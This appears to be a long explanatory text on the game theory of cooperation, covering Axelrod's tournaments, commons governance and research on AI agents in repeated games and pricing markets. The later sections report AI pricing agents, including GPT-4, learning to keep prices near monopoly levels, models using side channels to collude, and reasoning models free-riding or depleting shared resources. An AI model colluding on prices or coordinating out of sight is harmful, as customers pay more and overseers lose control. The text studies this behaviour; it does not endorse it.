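Tit for tat can never outscore the program it is playing, because it defects only in reply. It won the tournament by getting good results with many partners. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) prints scores that show how much forgiveness mattered. One entry, Downing, defected early and then tried to work out how its opponent responded. Tit for tat scored 597 against it, because the two soon returned to cooperation. James Friedman's entry, grim trigger, scored 207 against Downing and came seventh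 overall. Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear".

He then held a second tournament with 63 programs, whose authors had seen his analysis of the first. This time they did not know how long the matches would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round. Tit for tat won again.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code working and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. The field also suited tit for tat, because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with strategies like it. On average, the programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time. When Knight and colleagues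 added 209 later strategies, Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries.

The format of the first tournament also mattered. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol) and colleagues used the original scores to simulate a contest with three groups of five and a final between the group winners. Tit for tat won in only 11 per cent of the 756,756 possible group draws, while the original runner-up won in 30 per cent. They also note that tit for tat would have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won. This objection is weaker, because counting wins rewards a player for hurting its partner and turns the game into pure conflict.

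### Mistakes

Tit for tat's main weakness, already visible in 1979, is that one defection can set off repeated retaliation. A program called Joss played like tit for tat but occasionally defected after the other player had cooperated. Because of the retaliation that followed, tit for tat scored only 225 points against Joss.

Mistakes have the same effect. If lamp makers A and B both play tit for tat and A defects by mistake, B defects the next week while A returns to cooperation, and they keep taking turns defecting. Another mistake may end the cycle or turn it into mutual defection. Over a long enough game, each averages 1.5 instead of 2, even if mistakes are rare. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1 per cent of moves reversed at random, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat lost its lead.

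One remedy is *generous tit for tat*, which breaks the cycle by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects. Another is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made prominent in 1993. It repeats its last move after either of the two higher payoffs and switches after either of the two lower ones. If both players use it and A defects by mistake, A gets 3 and keeps defecting, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so they return to cooperation after one week of mutual defection.

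This quick recovery weakens the punishment for deliberate cheating. With the lamp makers' payoffs, a seller who defects on purpose gains 1 in the first week and loses 1 in the second, so anyone who discounts the future at all will do it. Win-stay, lose-shift also does badly against a player who always defects, because it switches back to cooperation every other week.

### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how a player can exploit the other's self-interest. A player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. Strategies that do this are called *zero-determinant*. Some are extortionate, meaning they guarantee their user a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

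In one such strategy for the lamp makers, A never cooperates after B has defected, and cooperates with a probability of 80 per cent after B has cooperated. If B cooperates in a fraction *y* of all weeks, A cooperates in a fraction 0.8*y*. Each act of cooperation lowers a seller's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so compared with permanent defection A gains 2*y* − 0.8*y* = 1.2*y* and B gains 1.6*y* − *y* = 0.6*y*. A's gain is always twice B's. B's best response is to cooperate every week, which gives B 1.6 and A 2.2. If B never cooperates, both fall back to 1.

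Extortion works less well when everyone tries it. If A and B both use this strategy, each one's gain must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. In a population where successful strategies spread, extortioners meet each other more often as their numbers grow, and they earn little. A player can also protect itself and still cooperate. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds, cooperates with copies of itself and never earns less than its opponent in the long run.

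For *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran about 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, with and without mistakes and with fixed or uncertain match lengths. No strategy did well in all of them. Extortionate strategies seldom reached the top, which the researchers attribute to their inability to settle into cooperation with strong opponents. Most of the leading strategies in standard tournaments had been trained by machine learning against many of the same opponents, so their success there is not very surprising, but it contradicts Axelrod's advice against being too clever.

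Winning strategies were usually nice, except where mistakes were common or matches were short, and they tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. They were also "a little envious", so they took advantage of weak opponents. Which strategy wins depends on the population, and one that wins among defectors may not make them more cooperative.

An earlier version of the paper, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), describes a 2004 tournament that a team from the University of Southampton won by entering many programs. These recognised each other by their opening moves, and most of them then let a few chosen programs exploit them. The chosen programs took the top three places, so cooperation within the team, at everyone else's expense, beat reciprocity.

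### Nowak's five routes to cooperation

Reciprocity between the same two players is only one way for cooperation to survive. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), Nowak considered an act that lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*, in a population where strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. Without another mechanism, defectors take over because they receive benefits without giving any. Nowak gave five mechanisms that can prevent this, each with a simple condition. For the lamp makers, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1.

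| Route | Condition for cooperation | With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: helping relatives | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is the degree of relatedness | Relatives must be closer than full siblings |
| Direct reciprocity: helping someone who may help in return | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of another round | Another round must be more likely than not |
| Indirect reciprocity: helping those known to help others | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | Players must know most reputations |
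| Network reciprocity: helping neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than two neighbours on average |
| Group selection: helping members of one's group | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups | More groups than members in a full group |

The threshold for direct reciprocity is one half, the same as for grim trigger, with the chance of another round as the discount factor. Kin selection can spread a gene for helping because relatives who receive the help may carry copies of it. In the network model, neighbouring cooperators help each other, but a cooperator with many neighbours gives up more because they have to help all of them. In the group model, defectors do better within each group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and replace the others.

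These formulas come from deliberately simple models, and biologists still dispute how much group selection matters in nature. The formulas also include only benefits within the population being modelled. Group selection depends on some groups displacing others, so it can favour people who are generous to their own group but no kinder to outsiders.

### Language models as players

Language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about this game, so it is hard to tell whether they reason about it or repeat that writing. Elif Akata and co-authors ran an influential early test, published in 2025 as *Playing repeated games with large language models*. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games against each other and against simple fixed strategies, with the number of rounds given in the prompts. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players scored 8 if they cooperated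 and 5 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player 0.

GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 kept defecting to the end, even if the other player cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when told in the prompt that the other player might make mistakes, although the payoffs stayed the same.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models take the discount factor into account. They used Axelrod's payoffs, for which the threshold is again one half, and told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. Six of the seven tournaments, including the three in the table below, began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, for a total of 24 players. After each of five phases, the more successful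 strategies gained copies and the less successful ones lost them.

| Chance of ending after each round | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory, since its cooperation collapsed when δ fell below one half. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had least to gain, and it had died out by the third phase. At the end, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other 8 played a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection. Two players using that version earn 1 each per round instead of the 3 they could have earned by cooperating, so selection had favoured the strategy that responded to the incentives and left the population worse off. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and the small number of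 copies makes the population results especially uncertain, but the gap in cooperation rates at 75 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

People tend to cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners changed. Most of the language models in the comparison showed no such drop, so the prospect of losing a partner's goodwill does not explain their cooperation. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and a Phi model cooperated 28 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 50 per cent with changing ones.

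In the largest comparison so far, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, usually for ten rounds with the end known in advance. In the social dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed far less in games that tested coordination or strategic reasoning, so a model's skill at such games is a poor guide to how cooperative it will be.

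The models differed most clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. In earlier rounds it usually matched its opponent's previous move, cooperating after 92.8 per cent of cooperative moves and only 4.5 per cent of defections. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may instead fail to apply backward induction.

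Some of the differences between models are hard to interpret because a model's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponent. The smaller models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while the most capable ones played only fixed strategies, and only once in each pairing. The choice of opponents is unlikely to explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, though, since it almost never cooperated even after its opponent had.

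Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that upgrades its purchasing agent could therefore lose a good working relationship with a supplier, even if the agent's instructions stay the same. Cooperation can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o tended to cooperate more when prompted in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

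## Shared pastures, fisheries and public goods

The two lamp makers could sustain cooperation because each could retaliate directly against the other. Herders who share a pasture can't target one neighbour in this way. A herder who responds to a neighbour's extra cow by adding another takes grass from everyone, including those who added none.

### Why users take too much

Suppose three herders share a pasture. The more cows graze there, the less each one eats, so with *N* cows, each gives 12 − *N* litres of milk a day. The herders as a group get the most milk from six cows, which give 6 litres each, or 36 in total. A herder with two of the six gets 12 litres.

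If A adds a third cow, it gives 5 litres, but each of the other six cows gives 1 litre less. Only two of those six belong to A, so A gains 3 litres while B and C lose 4 between them. B and C have the same reason to add a cow. Once all three have done so, each gets 9 litres instead of 12, and none of them can gain by adding or removing a cow alone. A single owner would bear the whole loss and so would have stopped at six. With eleven herders who own one cow each, the total falls to 11 litres, because each user bears less of the damage when there are more users.

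The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example, a herdsman keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so he and every other herdsman keep adding animals. Hardin wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He used the pasture to illustrate his main worry, population growth. He thought the remedy was either private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes. Overgrazing that ruins the land also harms people who come later and had no say in it.

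Public goods, such as the street lamp in the market example, present the same problem, except that people contribute too little instead of taking too much. In the standard experiment, four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 tokens and pays the group 1.6 in total. If *g*ᵢ is the number of tokens player *i* gives, that player earns 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

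A selfish player gives nothing, whatever the others do. If all four players reason this way, each ends up with 20, but each would get 32 if they all gave everything. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player gets 44 and the other three get 24 each. Such a player is a *free rider*, someone who benefits from other people's contributions without contributing.

People give more than this reasoning predicts. Affonso cites an average contribution of about 38 per cent of the tokens across many experiments. But contributions usually fall from round to round. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to people who will give if others do, but want to give a little less than the others. In a group of such people, contributions drift towards zero even if few of them are entirely selfish.

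### Commons that users govern

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had avoided the outcome Hardin predicted. One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss village where families grew hay on their own land and shared a pasture in the mountains above. A rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows up in summer than they could feed through the winter, so a family's share of the pasture depended on how much hay it had. Cheating was difficult because the villagers counted the cows and later used the count to divide the cheese. A local official could fine offenders and keep half the money, so the official had a reason to look for them. The villagers voted on the rules, and the pasture stayed productive for centuries.

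The fines were a form of mutual coercion, so Törbel does not contradict everything Hardin wrote. But many of his readers had concluded that only private ownership or state control could save a commons, and the village used neither on its pasture. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in his Econlib encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin.

Ostrom compared institutions that had lasted with others that had failed, and derived eight *design principles* from the ones that lasted.

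| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Rules that fit | Limits suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits |
| Collective choice | Most users can take part in changing the rules |
| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and its use |
| Graduated sanctions | First offences bring small penalties and repeated ones bring larger penalties |
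| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organise | The government lets users make their own rules |
| Nested organisation | In large systems, small groups run local affairs and join together in larger bodies |

The fishery around Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, was one of the failures. In the 1970s the government encouraged fishers to build larger trawlers, and the early profits attracted more boats. Soon each boat was catching less for the same effort. The crews of the trawlers and the small coastal boats quarrelled over the inshore waters, and no local body had the power to limit the number of boats or settle the dispute.

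Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles and found the principles well supported. They divided three of them in two. For example, they separated monitoring the users from monitoring the resource, since a village can know who fishes and still not know how many fish are left. Some critics had objected that fixed boundaries work better for a village meadow than for herders who follow the rain. Most of the evidence consists of case studies, so it is hard to tell how much the rules contribute to success. People who already trust each other, for example, may find it easier both to agree on rules and to use a resource sparingly.

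Clear boundaries also disadvantage outsiders. In Törbel, someone who moved to the village and bought land gained no right to the pasture. The villagers solved the problem among themselves partly by keeping other people out, and researchers who measure only the state of the grass will count this as a success.

### Paying to punish

Monitoring and sanctions are open to free riding too. Punishing a free rider uses up the punisher's own time or resources, while the whole group benefits if the free rider reforms. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and selfish players would leave it to others.

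Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would pay to punish free riders. Participants played a four-player public goods game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had each contributed and could buy punishment points against them. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some participants stayed in the same group throughout. Others changed groups every round, so they were unlikely to benefit if a free rider they had punished contributed more later.

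Players punished free riders both in fixed groups and in groups whose members changed. Without punishment, average contributions in the last round were about 3 tokens in fixed groups and 2 in changing ones. With punishment, they were about 18 and 12. Fixed groups contributed more, but the threat of punishment also raised contributions among near-strangers, which reciprocity between two players cannot explain.

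Punishment also uses up tokens, and at first the groups earned less with it than without it. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton reported in 2008 that groups earned more with punishment when the game lasted 50 rounds, because once people expect punishment, it is seldom needed.

Fehr and Gächter ran their experiment in Switzerland. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with students in 16 cities and found that punishment did not help everywhere. Players in Boston and Zurich mostly punished people who gave less than they did, while many in Athens and Muscat also punished people who gave more. With punishment available, contributions averaged 18 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

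Revenge is a likely reason for punishing cooperators. Players did not know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect high contributors. Such punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, though a comparison of 16 groups of students cannot show that these conditions caused it. Törbel's fines were less likely to start feuds because an official imposed them under rules the villagers had voted for.

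### Language models share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents can manage a commons. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

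GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but it kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up within about a month. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more than agents that could. Adding a greedy newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents reduced the survival rate from 53 to 33 per cent.

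Piatti and colleagues thought most models failed because they could not foresee the effects of their own actions. They therefore tried *universalization*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They reminded each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the reminder also included the sustainable amount, so not having to calculate it may have helped the agents more than the moral test did.

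Ignorance is only part of the explanation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), three peasants drew on a shared pool before a fourth agent, the king, who could take as much as it liked. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B could calculate a sustainable amount almost perfectly when tested separately, yet they exhausted the pool within two rounds. The stronger reasoning models o3 and o4-mini typically failed because, as peasants, they expected the king to take whatever they left, so they took it first. Understanding the game better did not save the pool, because restraint by the peasants would not have stopped the king.

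### Reasoning and free-riding

*Reasoning models* work through a problem step by step before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025) compared them with ordinary models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pot that was doubled and split equally, so a contributor got back 50 of their own 100 points. The table shows how often the models contributed in 100 trials.

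| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | Same model, extended thinking: 93 |

The paired models may also differ in other ways, but Li and Shirado got a similar result with a single model. GPT-4o's contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent when they made it reason in 15 steps.

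The reasoning models' free-riding was the right choice for a selfish player in a single round, but it reduced the group's earnings over repeated rounds. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, which gradually contributed less. Someone comparing the two assistants within a mixed group would choose o1, but if everyone did, they would all earn less than if everyone had chosen GPT-4o.

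Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game together for 15 rounds. In each round, the agents could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in a similar experiment, while o1-mini gave 5.4. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the people punished more often. More reasoning did not always mean less giving, since o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting and 12.6 on its high one, though the 12.6 comes from a single run.

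*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) suggests that reasoning moves models towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. Models would then free-ride in a public goods game and cooperate in a game that rewards a good reputation. Training also matters. In Affonso's comparison, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did, which fits the small drop for Claude in the table.

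In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents sharing a GovSim lake make their own rules, as Ostrom's villagers did. The agents wrote laws as short programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups that could not. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

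In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Lawmaking barely helped, raising the success rate from zero to 2.5 per cent of runs. The agents often proposed expelling members but nearly always voted against it. Extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, but all 11 successful groups had removed members, which Rehm's measure does not count as a failure. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start produced the same success rate, and ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members.

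Rehm also tested the same expulsion law in two forms. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the member who would be expelled, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Most agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

### Very large groups and people who never meet

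Ostrom chose to study small systems, with between about 50 and 15,000 users. Hardin doubted that sharing could work in large groups. In his Econlib entry, he pointed to the Hutterites, Christian farming communities that hold property in common. He said shame keeps people doing their part only in communities of up to about 150 members.

Ostrom's answer is nested organisation. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers on each irrigation canal choose their own officers, and representatives of the canals sit on a water court that has settled disputes for centuries. A farmer does not need to know everyone who uses the river, because others on the same canal can notice a theft and the court can punish it. Similarly, the players in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups had no lasting relationship, but they could see what each person gave and respond to it.

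Without that information, large groups do much worse than small ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small models write strategies as code, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instructions earned more. Agents could see how many others had cooperated, but not which ones. The table shows the groups' total payoffs at the end, on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible) to 100 per cent (the best).

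| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Groups of four sometimes contained only cooperators by chance, and these cooperators could do well enough for others to copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64, and selfish instructions took over. The simulation leaves out communication and reputation, so it shows what happens in a large population without any of Ostrom's institutions. Willis and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which AI companies' programs downloaded training data from small code-hosting websites so aggressively that some went down.

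Having many users does less harm if everyone follows the same principle. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes programs that learn to choose the catch that would be best if every user took it, a mathematical version of universalization. In a simplified GovSim lake, they took 10 tons each and kept the fishery going for the full year. The method also worked with 200 users. Five ordinary learning programs, each pursuing its own reward, emptied the lake in the first month. But the successful programs had to synchronize their exploration during training, and an outsider who joined them could still gain by taking more.

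Ostrom and four co-authors argued in 1999 that lessons from local commons would be hard to apply to global ones such as the atmosphere and the oceans. Users of these global commons follow no common principle and have no world government to enforce one. States usually have to consent to the rules that bind them, so any of them can refuse or hold out for better terms. There is also only one atmosphere, so states can't learn from failures elsewhere as a village can learn from its neighbours.

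People who are not yet born cannot monitor, punish or vote. In a 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and three co-authors, each group decided how much of a resource to leave for the next group. When members chose individually, a minority who took far too much almost always destroyed the resource. When the group voted and the median vote bound everyone, the resource consistently survived. Most participants were willing to leave enough for successors who could give them nothing in return, but voting worked only if it also bound the people who were unwilling to do so.

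## Sellers that let algorithms set their prices

Herders who limit grazing on a shared pasture protect something they all need. Sellers who cooperate by not cutting prices also benefit, but their customers pay more. Competition between the sellers would lower prices, so it matters whether pricing software learns to cooperate.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

When two sellers offer identical goods and buyers choose the cheaper one, either seller can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. As *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) explains, this undercutting should push the price down to the cost of production. If buyers see the goods as somewhat different, a small price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers, so undercutting stops being profitable while the price is still above cost. The price at which this happens is the *competitive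 price*, which is the Nash equilibrium when sellers set prices only once. The *monopoly price* is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximize their combined profit.

Suppose two sellers offer lamps that cost $1 each to make, and there are 100 possible customers. If the sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂ dollars, the fraction of customers who buy from the first is e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) divided by e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1, where the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Most of the experiments below use this formula or a similar one.

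| | Price | Lamps sold by each | Profit for each | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | $1.47 | 47 | $22 | 6 |
| Monopoly | $1.93 | 36 | $34 | 27 |

At the monopoly price, the two sellers together earn $23 more. The customers lose about $39, because most pay more and some go without a lamp they would have bought. The sellers' cooperation therefore moves money from buyers to sellers and also destroys about $16 of value.

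Each seller is still tempted to cheat. If one charges $1.66 while the other stays at $1.93, the cheaper seller earns $41 that round and the other earns $20. But if the other then switches to the competitive price for good, the cheater gives up more than $11 in every later round. By the calculation for grim trigger, cheating is unprofitable if the discount factor is above about 0.4. The threat of a price war can therefore keep prices high without any agreement. The folk theorem allows many other stable prices too, so only experiments can show which ones pricing software reaches.

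### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment, which used the market in the lamp example. Each seller was a program that used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning from experience. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored both sellers' prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an estimate of how much each price would earn in each situation, counting later profits as well as immediate ones.

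After every round, each program updated one of its 3,375 estimates. The new estimate was (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the situation that followed), where α sets how quickly the program learns and δ is the discount factor, which was 0.95. At first the programs chose prices at random, and over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about demand, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

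The algorithms nevertheless learned to set prices well above the competitive level. Depending on the settings, they earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that sellers would make by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because badly trained programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, both programs had been charging $1.78, and the other responded by cutting its price to about $1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts reduced the profit of the program that made them. Programs that had no memory, or that gave little weight to future profits, priced close to the competitive level, as theory predicts when punishment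 is impossible or ineffective.

None of the programs learned grim trigger, a strategy that never forgives. They all tried random prices while they learned, so grim trigger would soon have trapped them in a price war. Their strategies were more like the forgiving ones that did well in Axelrod's tournaments.

The collusion weakened with more sellers but did not end. The programs captured 85 per cent of the extra profit with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments, groups of four people almost never managed to keep prices high without talking to each other, though some groups in later experiments did.

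The main objection is how long the programs take to learn. With middling settings, their behaviour took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would be more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier, and that they deliberately chose a slow method. The cause of the high prices is also disputed. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites later work showing that programs can get stuck at high prices because they stopped experimenting too soon. The forced price cuts are good evidence against this explanation in Calvano's own market, but they do not show what happens with other learning methods.

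Prices can also be high without retaliation. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, two pricing algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium near the monopoly price even though neither contains a threat. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that simple algorithms can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium when some firms update their prices more often than others. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if it knows that a faster one will respond almost immediately.

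### German petrol stations

Real markets are harder to study because companies rarely reveal how they set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined petrol stations in Germany, where self-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. German law makes petrol prices public, which gave the researchers a detailed record. Public prices help drivers find cheap petrol, but they may also help stations keep prices high, because stations can see immediately when a rival cuts its price.

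The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and in how it responded to rivals, oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

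Stations that buy the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted it as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost, by roughly 15 per cent. Drivers' bills rose by a much smaller percentage, because the margin is only part of the pump price.

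The increase occurred only at stations that had local competitors. If the software had simply been better at predicting what drivers would pay, stations without rivals should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all the stations had adopted the software, and the rise was almost 40 per cent. This fits the theory, because one program cannot keep prices high while a neighbouring station keeps undercutting it. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, the stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but their response to price increases did not change.

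This is strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but how it did so is uncertain. The study could not show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program, which might have passed information between them, or different programs that had each learned to avoid price wars. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the companies. In Sweden, where only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023, margins were on average somewhat lower with it. This contradicts the German result less than it seems to, because so few adopters would seldom have competed with each other. Hammond and colleagues and many others quote increases of 9 and 28 per cent for Germany, but those figures come from a 2020 draft of the study.

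### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained, so they can set prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was also an AI system.

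The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones, with profits close to the monopoly maximum. When asked, agents given the first version also stated that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed how much weight they gave this fact when setting prices.

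The agents' notes about avoiding price wars may partly explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, by about 5 per cent of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. These effects were modest, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned a price war.

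A shopkeeper could take part in collusion without knowing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no. The August 2026 version of their paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. It also mentions that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, and several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. The agents in the experiment could communicate only through prices, so the results may understate how much such agents would collude. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

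### What happens when sellers differ

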